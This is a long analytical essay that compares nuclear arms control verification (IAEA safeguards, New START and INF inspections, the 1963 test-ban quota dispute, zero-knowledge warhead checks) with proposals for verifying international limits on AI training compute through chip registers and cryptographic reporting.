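New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The estimate of 1,700 deployed warheads is consistent with that limit because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Both countries said they were still observing the limits. Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

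The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. Almost eight months later its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In October Peskov called the situation extremely dangerous, and Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (2026, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*). Blinova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reports that the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Even if her account is accurate, such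 a statement does not limit any weapons.

The NPT remains legally in force with nearly all its members, but it is weaker politically. The conference that reviews it every five years ended in May without an agreed document for the third time in a row, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also points to France's plan to enlarge its arsenal and use it to reassure other European states. If alliances did as much to prevent proliferation as the treaty's critics believe, doubts about American protection may matter more than the failed conference.

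Agreements with independent verification had become rare long before New START lapsed. Wan and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires both sides to trust each other and feel highly vulnerable at the same time. Rivals who felt vulnerable but had little trust could still agree to the test ban and the ABM Treaty, which relied on each side watching the other from a distance, but they opened their missile bases to each other only once the Cold War was ending.

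Including China makes parity much harder. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, but it is still far smaller than the American and Russian ones. A cap at current levels would fix China in third place, much as an early freeze would have fixed the Soviet Union in second. Equal caps would leave each country with half as many warheads as the other two combined. If the United States insisted on matching Russia and China together, either of them could make the same demand, and all three demands cannot be met unless no country has any warheads.

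Perry World House doubts that superpower arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers and proposes starting with the use of AI in nuclear forces. It argues that although AI changes quickly, an agreement made now could stay relevant for years because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command systems than for commercial AI, where a company can release a new model within months. The proposal also has an attraction for Beijing, since China would be the smallest of three powers in talks about warheads but one of the two leaders, with the United States, in talks about AI.

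## How do inspectors check a nuclear promise, and what could they count in AI?

Anyone who proposes a limit on AI has to explain how one country would know that another was complying. Nuclear history offers two quite different methods, and Panda and McKeon observe that people writing about AI often switch freely between the two. Under safeguards, the IAEA inspects within a country to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Under an arms control treaty, rivals check each other's weapons by rules negotiated for that treaty.

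The two methods can tolerate different amounts of error. A country under safeguards has promised to have no bombs, so it is a serious failure if enough plutonium for one goes missing. Under New START, one hidden missile among hundreds would hardly have changed the balance. An AI agreement could resemble either. A ban on training models above some level of ability might fail if inspectors missed a single run, while an agreement to keep two countries' computing power roughly equal could survive a good deal of miscounting. Saying that an agreement "has inspections" also means little, because, as *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) stresses, some verification tools are much stronger than others.

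### Weighing plutonium

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear facilities, the operators keep accounts of the material in them, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. For each area of a plant and each accounting period they work out the "material unaccounted for", which the IAEA (2022) defines in its safeguards glossary as the difference between what the books show and what is physically there:

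unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends with 317 kg, 3 kg is missing.

How inspectors interpret a missing 3 kg depends on the form of the material. They can count sealed fuel assemblies one by one, so any difference from the records calls for an investigation. With liquids and powders there is always some difference, because scales and samples are imprecise and material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors must judge whether the difference is larger than these causes would explain.

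Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that critics think these amounts are two to eight times too high.

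Accounting works worst at large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014) reports that Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year. SRS Watch (2023), a campaign group, cites a Japanese industry figure of 6.6 tonnes and says the plant was then 25 years behind schedule. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent when such a plant balances its plutonium accounts. At eight tonnes a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

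This is a standard error, so honest books will quite often be out by more than 80 kg. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap is so large that honest error would produce it one time in twenty. They must then wait for a gap of

1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg.

A state that took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. It would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the chance to reach 95 per cent.

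If inspectors close the books every month, they have a better chance of noticing 8 kg disappear at once, because about 667 kg passes through in a month and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. But a state could take less than 700 grams a month and still have 8 kg by the end of the year. And if a scale always reads slightly low, the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) claimed that IAEA technology at Rokkasho would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms a year. The arithmetic supports this claim if inspectors use only the plant's accounts. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the IAEA's detection goals were also hard to meet at Barnwell, a large plant that the United States had built by the late 1970s. But inspectors also seal containers, install cameras, and compare a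 plant's layout with the plans that the state submitted. A state would have to get the plutonium past these checks too, so the 80 kg is the uncertainty in the accounts, not the amount that someone could remove undetected.

### Samples and schedules

Inspectors save effort by sampling. If a store held 100 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, a state could take 8 kg by emptying four of them. Inspectors who checked 44 cans at random would find at least one empty can about nine times in ten. If the state instead took 80 grams from every can, it would have the same 8 kg, and inspectors could detect the loss in any can, but only with an instrument that could measure a 4 per cent shortfall. The IAEA therefore makes quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few. For the most sensitive material, Baker reports, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance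 of detecting a diversion.

Inspectors also have to detect a violation in time for other states to react. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb components in seven to ten days. Starting from pure plutonium compounds would take one to three weeks, from plutonium in used fuel one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces an older IAEA rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times.

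Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, with the shortest interval for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Even with monthly visits, a state could finish making the metal parts for a bomb a week or more before inspectors arrive. The IAEA adds some visits at random times to narrow this gap, but critics say that modern enrichment plants work too fast for the old schedule.

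### Sites that nobody declared

Even perfect accounts do not reveal a plant that a state has left out. The safeguards agreements of the 1970s were designed to check declared material at known sites. According to Baker, no state has ever tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued the bomb through secret facilities, which the agreements did not enable the IAEA to find.

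After Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997. States that accept it must report more activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors may also visit almost any location in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with a cloth to look for particles of nuclear material. They found uranium particles this way at three undeclared sites in Iran.

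The inspectors still need to know where to look, and Baker finds that they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. It also takes them a long time to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

### Counting missiles

Treaty verification began with satellites. The American and Soviet governments used them, presumably together with spies, to check the 1972 limits on missiles and missile defences, because Moscow rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. Satellites are good at finding silos, which are large and don't move, but much less useful for counting the warheads on a missile or seeing what is inside a factory.

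Later treaties also required each side to tell the other how many missiles, bombers or launchers it had at each base, and to keep the figures up to date. A government can still lie in such a declaration, but the detail makes a lie easier to catch. American inspectors can expose a false figure for one Russian base in a single visit, whereas they would have to visit many bases to disprove a national total.

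The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. They checked compliance with satellites, data exchanges and inspections on the ground. Each side also stationed about 30 monitors outside a missile factory in the other's country. The monitors watched the perimeter and checked whatever left through the gates, but did not go inside. *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts that Americans spent two decades outside a Russian factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

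New START dropped these permanent posts, which were expensive and reportedly not very useful. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, while the yearly quotas in the treaties that Baker examined ranged from 10 to 28. Inspectors picked a base at short notice and counted the warheads on a missile, after the host had put soft covers over the warheads to hide their design. Most of the tools were simple, such as tape measures and serial numbers.

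This record looks good but has had few serious tests. Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation under the three treaties with extensive inspections, when the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The accusation came 26 years after the treaty entered into force, long after its inspections had ended, and Baker tentatively concludes that American intelligence monitored compliance adequately without them. A network of about 300 sensor stations has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

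No verification system gives certainty, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. A War on the Rocks article on verifying AI limits cites the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could estimate how many earthquakes might look like tests, but political leaders had to decide how many unexplained tremors to tolerate.

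### Chips in place of plutonium

Inspectors might count chips, which are often compared to fissile material. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* applies this comparison to military AI, on the grounds that computing leaves a measurable footprint. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* starts instead from the inspectors' methods and goes through the IAEA's tools one by one.

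Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. Like sealed fuel assemblies, they are separate items that can each carry a serial number. An honest count should therefore balance exactly, with no error from imprecise scales, unless somebody has lost, scrapped or smuggled chips.

To know what size of error matters, inspectors would need an equivalent of the significant quantity. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An American order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above this level, and the European Union sets its own threshold ten times lower. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is roughly 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and the run lasts 90 days. The developer needs

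10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With their servers and cooling, these would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone who can study satellite images and power lines.

If a country had five million such chips (an invented figure) and its register lost track of 1 per cent of them, 50,000 would be missing, more than enough for one such run. That is better than the plutonium plant's ten significant quantities, but the advantage won't last long, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute.

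### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year. The table shows what it would take to match the original run.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Days needed on 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 90 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 3 |

After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 3,600 chips and about 5 megawatts, which might fit in an ordinary industrial building. The 50,000 missing chips would be enough for nearly fourteen such runs at once. A state that diverted 32,000 chips would finish a run in ten days, so monthly inspections could come too late. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips, the power and the time needed.

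A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would therefore stop covering models as capable as those that led the parties to choose it, because developers could legally train them with a ninth of that compute. If the treaty capped training at 10²⁶, the cap would in effect loosen threefold every year, because a run at the limit would produce a steadily better model. The significant quantity of plutonium is more stable. Better bomb designs may need somewhat less material, but nobody expects the necessary amount to fall by two-thirds every year.

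The parties could lower the threshold as methods improve, and Baker favours updating it so that it still covers dangerous development. But a threshold of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would cover many more developers and harmless runs, so inspectors would have more to check while forbidden runs became easier to hide. Someone would also have to measure progress in methods that companies keep secret.

Inspectors could also test what a model can do. Baker's example is a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks. Inspectors could then use a compute threshold to choose which training runs to test, which seems better than treating it as a measure of danger, though it doesn't help with a run they never hear about.

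### Runs in pieces and compute after training

A developer could also split a training run across sites. If it spread the 32,000 chips evenly over ten sites, each would have 3,200, and a rule applied to one building at a time might miss all of them. Exchanging model updates between sites slows training, but the sites can train separately and merge their results at intervals. To catch this, inspectors would have to add up chips across sites and owners, possibly in several countries.

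War on the Rocks treats hidden clusters, divided training runs and better algorithms as separate problems. Inspectors have to detect hidden clusters and, when a run is divided, attribute its pieces to the same developer. Better algorithms let a model do more with the same compute, so even a run that obeys the rules may produce a result the parties wanted to avoid. Sharper satellite images would help inspectors find hidden clusters but would not address better algorithms.

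Compute after the main training run makes the count harder still. As a rough rule, running a model takes two operations per weight for each token it produces. For a model with 100 billion weights, 10²⁶ operations would pay for

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 500 trillion tokens of output. Developers use some of this output in the further training that rewards successful answers. Much of the compute can go into generating the answers, so a treaty that counted only the adjustments to the weights would leave out a large part of the work. Customers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, or by running many copies of it. A model trained below the threshold might then do what the treaty was meant to prevent.

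This is a strong objection to limits on training runs but a weaker one to counting chips. Heavy use of AI also requires chips, so a complete register would put a ceiling on training and use together. But a register shows only where the chips are. A state can switch chips from permitted to forbidden work without moving them, whereas it has to remove plutonium from a civilian plant to build a bomb. Panda and McKeon warn that definitions and mechanics are both tedious and critical in nuclear verification. An AI treaty would need to define a training run precisely, and inspectors would need some way to see what the chips had been used for.

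### Baker's conditions for optimism

Baker thinks inspectors could get this information if chips recorded it themselves. He builds on a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which a chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer keeps a log of the training run. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips and check whether the log accounts for them, repeating small parts of the training if necessary.

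Sampling makes this less laborious. In the imagined country with five million chips, a run on 32,000 of them would involve 0.64 per cent of the total. Inspectors who examined about 470 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had taken part. Once the same run needed only 3,600 chips, they would have to examine about 4,200 for the same chance. Both figures assume that every chip is on the register and that nobody has tampered with the record.

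Baker is conditionally optimistic. He argues that preparation could reduce each of the three main obstacles to a level that some nuclear system has handled successfully. These obstacles are fears that inspection would expose secrets or invite sabotage, the direct costs, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. There is precedent for disclosing the location of data centres, since nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no more than what states accept for nonproliferation. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

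To prepare as Baker advises, engineers would have to develop chip checks that protect private data, resist tampering and have an acceptable cost. Governments would have to set up a limited system early, with powers that they could extend quickly once they had the political will. Baker gives this advice because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspectors began with research reactors, and the superpowers opened their medium-range missiles to inspection before their long-range ones.

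His conclusion applies only to training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that ordinary chips can't be used to get round the rules. The table above suggests that this assumption will become harder to meet as the number of chips needed falls. Baker also sets aside whether states would want a treaty, and he accepts that they are probably less willing to pay for verification in AI than in the nuclear case.

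Baker's nuclear evidence is also limited. He finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, but also very few known attempts to cheat them. Even catching three cheating states out of three would not prove that a system is reliable, because one that misses half of all violations would do the same one time in eight. Baker describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against a secret weapons programme.

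### What exists and what is still a design

Under the model agreement in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of compute on covered chips. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run secretariat would compare the declarations and records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for controlled access to a site if they did not match. Each side could keep developing AI, since the purpose would be to give both countries warning. That is easier to accept than a cap, but a country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to warn its rival.

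Several parts of such a system already exist, mostly developed for other purposes. Satellites can find large data centres. Chip makers' sales records could form the start of a register, although smuggling would soon put it out of date. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can issue a cryptographically signed report on the software that controls them. Nvidia developed this feature to reassure customers who rent chips from a cloud provider, so it is not guaranteed to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips and can open them up in a laboratory.

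Cryptographers also have methods for checking a calculation without seeing the data behind it. As Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, then shows the other the result and evidence that it ran the right program on the right data. A laboratory might use such a method to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing how it trained the model. The strongest proofs take far more computing than the original calculation, so they are impractical for a whole frontier run today. These methods also cover only the runs that a party submits, so they cannot reveal a cluster that it has kept off the register.

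Nobody has yet shown that the pieces would work together against a determined state. War on the Rocks argues that the records should let inspectors confirm compliance and learn nothing else, but calls it conjecture whether monitoring frontier compute can achieve this. Even records of when chips were busy might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI could extract more from them years later. The secretariat and the legal powers behind it have been proposed but do not yet exist.

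Panda and McKeon want experts to do the technical work now, even while a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between specialists in nuclear and AI verification. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure the yield of one of its underground nuclear explosions, to try out methods for verifying a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not ratified. They ratified it in 1990, after strengthening its verification rules. In a modest AI version of these tests, two governments might each run a small, harmless training job, let the other side's inspectors check its size, and have their own engineers try to cheat.

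## Why do states refuse inspections that could make them safer?

In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Foreign teams would have visited the sites of some tremors that distant instruments could not identify. Both governments said they wanted the treaty, but they had arrived at their numbers in different ways.

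The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean (1963), explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the United States had originally wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists claimed there were no more than 60 of these a year on their territory, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, which could have meant up to 20 inspections. After research improved the instruments, Dean spoke of eight to ten, and in February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

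The Soviet number, three inspections a year, was not based on any such calculation. Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov told Dean that each country's own instruments were good enough and that inspections were unnecessary. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev often said three a year would do and that any more would amount to spying. Three was therefore roughly as many as he would tolerate to get a treaty. Khrushchev also believed, after conversations held without an interpreter, that Dean had already offered two to four, which Dean denied.

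The two sides did not agree on what they were counting. Kuznetsov spoke of inspections by invitation, while Dean wanted an unquestioned right to inspect. Secretary of State Rusk complained that nobody had answered the question "the number of what?", and his delegation repeated his remarks in the United Nations record of the Geneva talks.

Neither three nor seven visits would have been certain to expose a secret test. Suppose that one of 60 unidentified tremors is a secret test, that inspectors choose sites at random, and that a visit always reveals the truth. Three visits would find the test 5 per cent of the time, and seven would find it 12 per cent of the time. If ten of the 60 were secret tests, three visits would catch at least one 43 per cent of the time, and seven would do so 74 per cent of the time. Seven visits would therefore have deterred a series of tests much better than three,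 but would have done little to deter a single test. Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious sites, but they might have found nothing even where a test had taken place.

Dean also objected that, with a quota of two or three, the United States would never dare to use its last inspection, so it could really use only one. In April, reporters described a compromise that would have eased this problem by allowing about 30 inspections over seven years (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). But on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three (State Department, *Editorial Note*), and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

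### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for disputes like this one. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could save money and keep the same balance of power if both agreed to hold fewer. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for why such deals are rare, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

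States refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than they came to find out. A team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its guards and radars are, which would help an attacker. A deal therefore has to give inspectors enough access to expose cheating in time, but not so much that their side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Some invented numbers show how these two requirements can conflict. State B has promised not to build a weapon, and state A inspects it. B would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if A caught it. If *t* is the chance that A catches it, cheating does not pay when

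4(1 − t) < 6t, so t must be above 0.4.

The same inspections reveal B's military weaknesses. Suppose A would lose 3 by breaking the deal but could gain 5t by exploiting what it had learned. A will keep the deal only if

5t < 3, so t must be below 0.6.

Both states would accept any level of inspection that gives A a chance, *t*, of between 0.4 and 0.6 of catching B. But suppose B keeps more of its secrets in the places that inspectors need to see, so that A could gain 10*t*. B is then safe only if *t* is below 0.3, but A still needs *t* to be above 0.4. No level of inspection then satisfies both states, even though both would be better off with a deal that they both kept.

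If A's satellites alone gave it a 45 per cent chance of catching B, the two could make a deal without inspections. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missile launchers in 1972 but had failed to agree on a similar freeze in 1964, before satellites had improved enough.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because A could keep inspecting more closely. The deal fails because A cannot credibly promise not to use what else it learns.

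### How well does the theory fit?

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a good example. The great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count because they took years to build in open dockyards. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces, because a civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could tell whether it had. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how few war supplies it had. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and its ministers feared that France would stop relying on the promise if it learned how low those supplies were.

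Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the weapons. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in the inspection teams. Captured tapes show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

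Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The claim about inspections is more convincing than the claim about war, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed.

The evidence about Moscow in 1963 is weaker. Coe and Vaynman cite a secret paper, written that year for the American arms control agency, which said the Soviet Union mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for an attack on its forces. But this was an American guess about Soviet motives, and a government that intended to cheat would have raised the same objection. Dean had offered to discuss concentrating inspections in regions where earthquakes were common, which would have spared most of the Soviet heartland. Kuznetsov showed no interest, which suggests that he was worried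 about more than particular bases. The secret paper also mentions that Soviet leaders objected in principle to any authority on their territory that they did not control.

Domestic politics is the main rival explanation. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to thorough nuclear verification have been political, both at home and abroad. Kennedy had to get any treaty through a sceptical Senate, though he told Khrushchev that Congress was not the only reason inspections mattered (Kennedy 1963). Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves quarrel over verification because it is risky. If inspections carried no military risk, a government could satisfy its hawks by accepting the strictest system anyone proposed. This argument works well for senators who worry about cheating, but not for politicians who oppose any agreement with the enemy and use verification as an excuse.

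### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how closely the technology is tied to the rest of the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the forbidden work would take place inside ordinary industry, close inspection exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Arms control is hardest when both conditions hold.

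A missile silo is a favourable case for inspection because it has no civilian use and satellite photographs of it reveal little about anything else.

Biological weapons are close to the opposite extreme. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the company that owns it may have valuable processes in the same building. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Negotiations to create one failed partly because states disagreed over commercial secrets, export controls and research on defences against biological attack. The United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite.

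An AI data centre falls somewhere between the two, according to Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the War on the Rocks article that proposed the model agreement on declaring large training runs, he accepts that outsiders have a good chance of finding a large cluster, but says the same chips may serve customers, run scientific research and analyse intelligence.

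An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they calculated. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were. They might reveal which sites did secret government work and how a company trained its best models.

Companies would also fear theft, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have nearly the whole product. A company could reasonably refuse access for that reason even if it had kept every promise.

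### How the INF Treaty got round the problem

The first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, ran into this trade-off. Unlike missiles in silos, these moved on launchers, often at night, so satellites could easily miss them. The United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that made stealth aircraft and other secret equipment.

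The second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, produced the more limited system, which placed monitors at the gates of one missile factory in each country. Help Net Security notes that a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, had the same first stage as a permitted one, the SS-25, so inspectors could not rely on appearance. American engineers devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. American officials knew this system would miss some violations but thought it would catch enough.

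The Soviet side also changed its mind about the danger. Memoirs and records of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, show that the leaders came to think their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Revealing these secrets would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them much. The precedent is encouraging because it shows that a government can be wrong about how much inspections would harm it. However, it took new Soviet leaders to reach that conclusion. Vaynman has since argued, in a 2026 book, that the uncertainty created by changes of leadership can help rivals agree.

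The arrangement also depended on the size of the missiles, which made them hard to hide as they left the factory. An AI developer, by contrast, can send a finished model over a network.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the third party, and after Iraq few governments would be confident that a rival's spies could be kept off the inspection team. Engineers have therefore tried to build a machine to do the job instead.

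An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only a simple result. To check that a sealed container holds a warhead, it might measure the radiation from the plutonium inside, compare the measurement with an agreed standard, and turn on a green or a red light. The inspectors never see the measurement. But the country that owns the warhead has to be sure that the device does not secretly record it, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged the device to show green.

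In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid making the sensitive measurement at all. They adapted a cryptographic technique, the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method compares a warhead due for dismantling with one that everybody accepts as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it from a deployed missile.

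A machine fires neutrons through each object at a set of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that get through would normally reveal the design, so before the test the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total to the same number everywhere. For illustration, suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. The host loads the first with 700 counts and the second with 300. If the object is genuine, both detectors total about 1,000 and the inspectors see a blank image. If somebody has swapped the plutonium for another material, the totals are uneven.

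The host prepares one set of detectors for each object, so it could cheat by loading a set to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which set to use with each object. A set made for the fake then has an even chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, where it would produce an uneven image. If the test were repeated ten times, the host would have less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection. The random variation in neutron counts does not reveal the warhead's design, because the host adds matching variation to the counts it loads.

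Glaser, Goldston and other colleagues later tested a version of the method on patterns of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it. The method shows only that two objects match, so inspectors still need a genuine warhead for comparison, and they learn nothing about warheads hidden elsewhere.

### Better monitoring can be better spying

Better technology may not solve the problem. Daley accepts that satellites, sensors and automated analysis can let states learn more from a distance, but argues that they also make it possible to extract more secrets from whatever data a state hands over. For example, an analyst could combine harmless-looking reports on chip use with electricity records, job advertisements and research papers to work out when a company would finish its next model. The same records would reveal more as AI improved.

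He thinks this could start a cycle. A state that fears these inferences shares less data. Its rival then becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state more afraid. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder.

The invented numbers above illustrate when this would happen. With secrets worth 5t to A, any chance of detection between 40 and 60 per cent was acceptable. If better analysis doubled both the chance of detection and the value of the secrets A got from each visit, A could make half as many visits and both sides would be where they were. But if the chance of detection doubled while the value of the secrets tripled, A would gain 7.5t even with half as many visits. The upper limit would fall to 3 ÷ 7.5, or 40 per cent, which is also the lower limit, leaving no room for a deal.

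So Daley's conclusion follows only if inspectors' ability to infer secrets improves faster than their ability to detect violations. Nobody has measured this for AI, but there is reason to expect states to act as if it were true. A cautious inspecting state will rely only on detection methods it has seen work, while a cautious inspected state will assume its rival can already infer whatever it might one day learn to. Panda and McKeon warn against such worst-case thinking in verification, but their warning may not be enough to stop it.

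Daley mainly calls for what he terms filterability. A monitoring system's designers should make it possible to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they were not meant to see. The INF factory sensor came close to this standard for one type of missile.

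### Could the chips report for themselves?

Supporters of cryptographic verification can reply that AI suits this standard better than missiles did, because computers can do the separation themselves. A chip that recorded its own training work, as in the design Baker builds on, could send out only a signed statement that it had not been used in an undeclared run above the threshold.

This would answer much of Daley's worry about future inference. If a joint secretariat received a single yes-or-no answer each month for a whole country, a year's reports would contain at most twelve yes-or-no facts, and even a vastly more capable AI could not extract more from them. Daley grants that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its messages reveal, as long as its assumptions hold. He also cites recent work that measured and reduced the leakage in six narrow verification tasks.

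No one has proven that the assumptions would hold against a determined government. Both sides would have reason to distrust the chips, as with the information barrier. If an American company designed chips for Chinese data centres, Chinese officials might fear a hidden transmitter, while American officials might fear that somebody had opened the chips and changed what they reported. Engineers from both countries could examine a random sample of chips together, but nobody has shown that this would reliably find a well-hidden alteration.

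A state looking for chips that send no reports would still need satellite images, power records, suppliers' accounts and spies, and cryptography does not limit what those reveal. If a report came back "no", or never arrived, the secretariat would want to visit the site, and the inspected state would then be most worried about its secrets.

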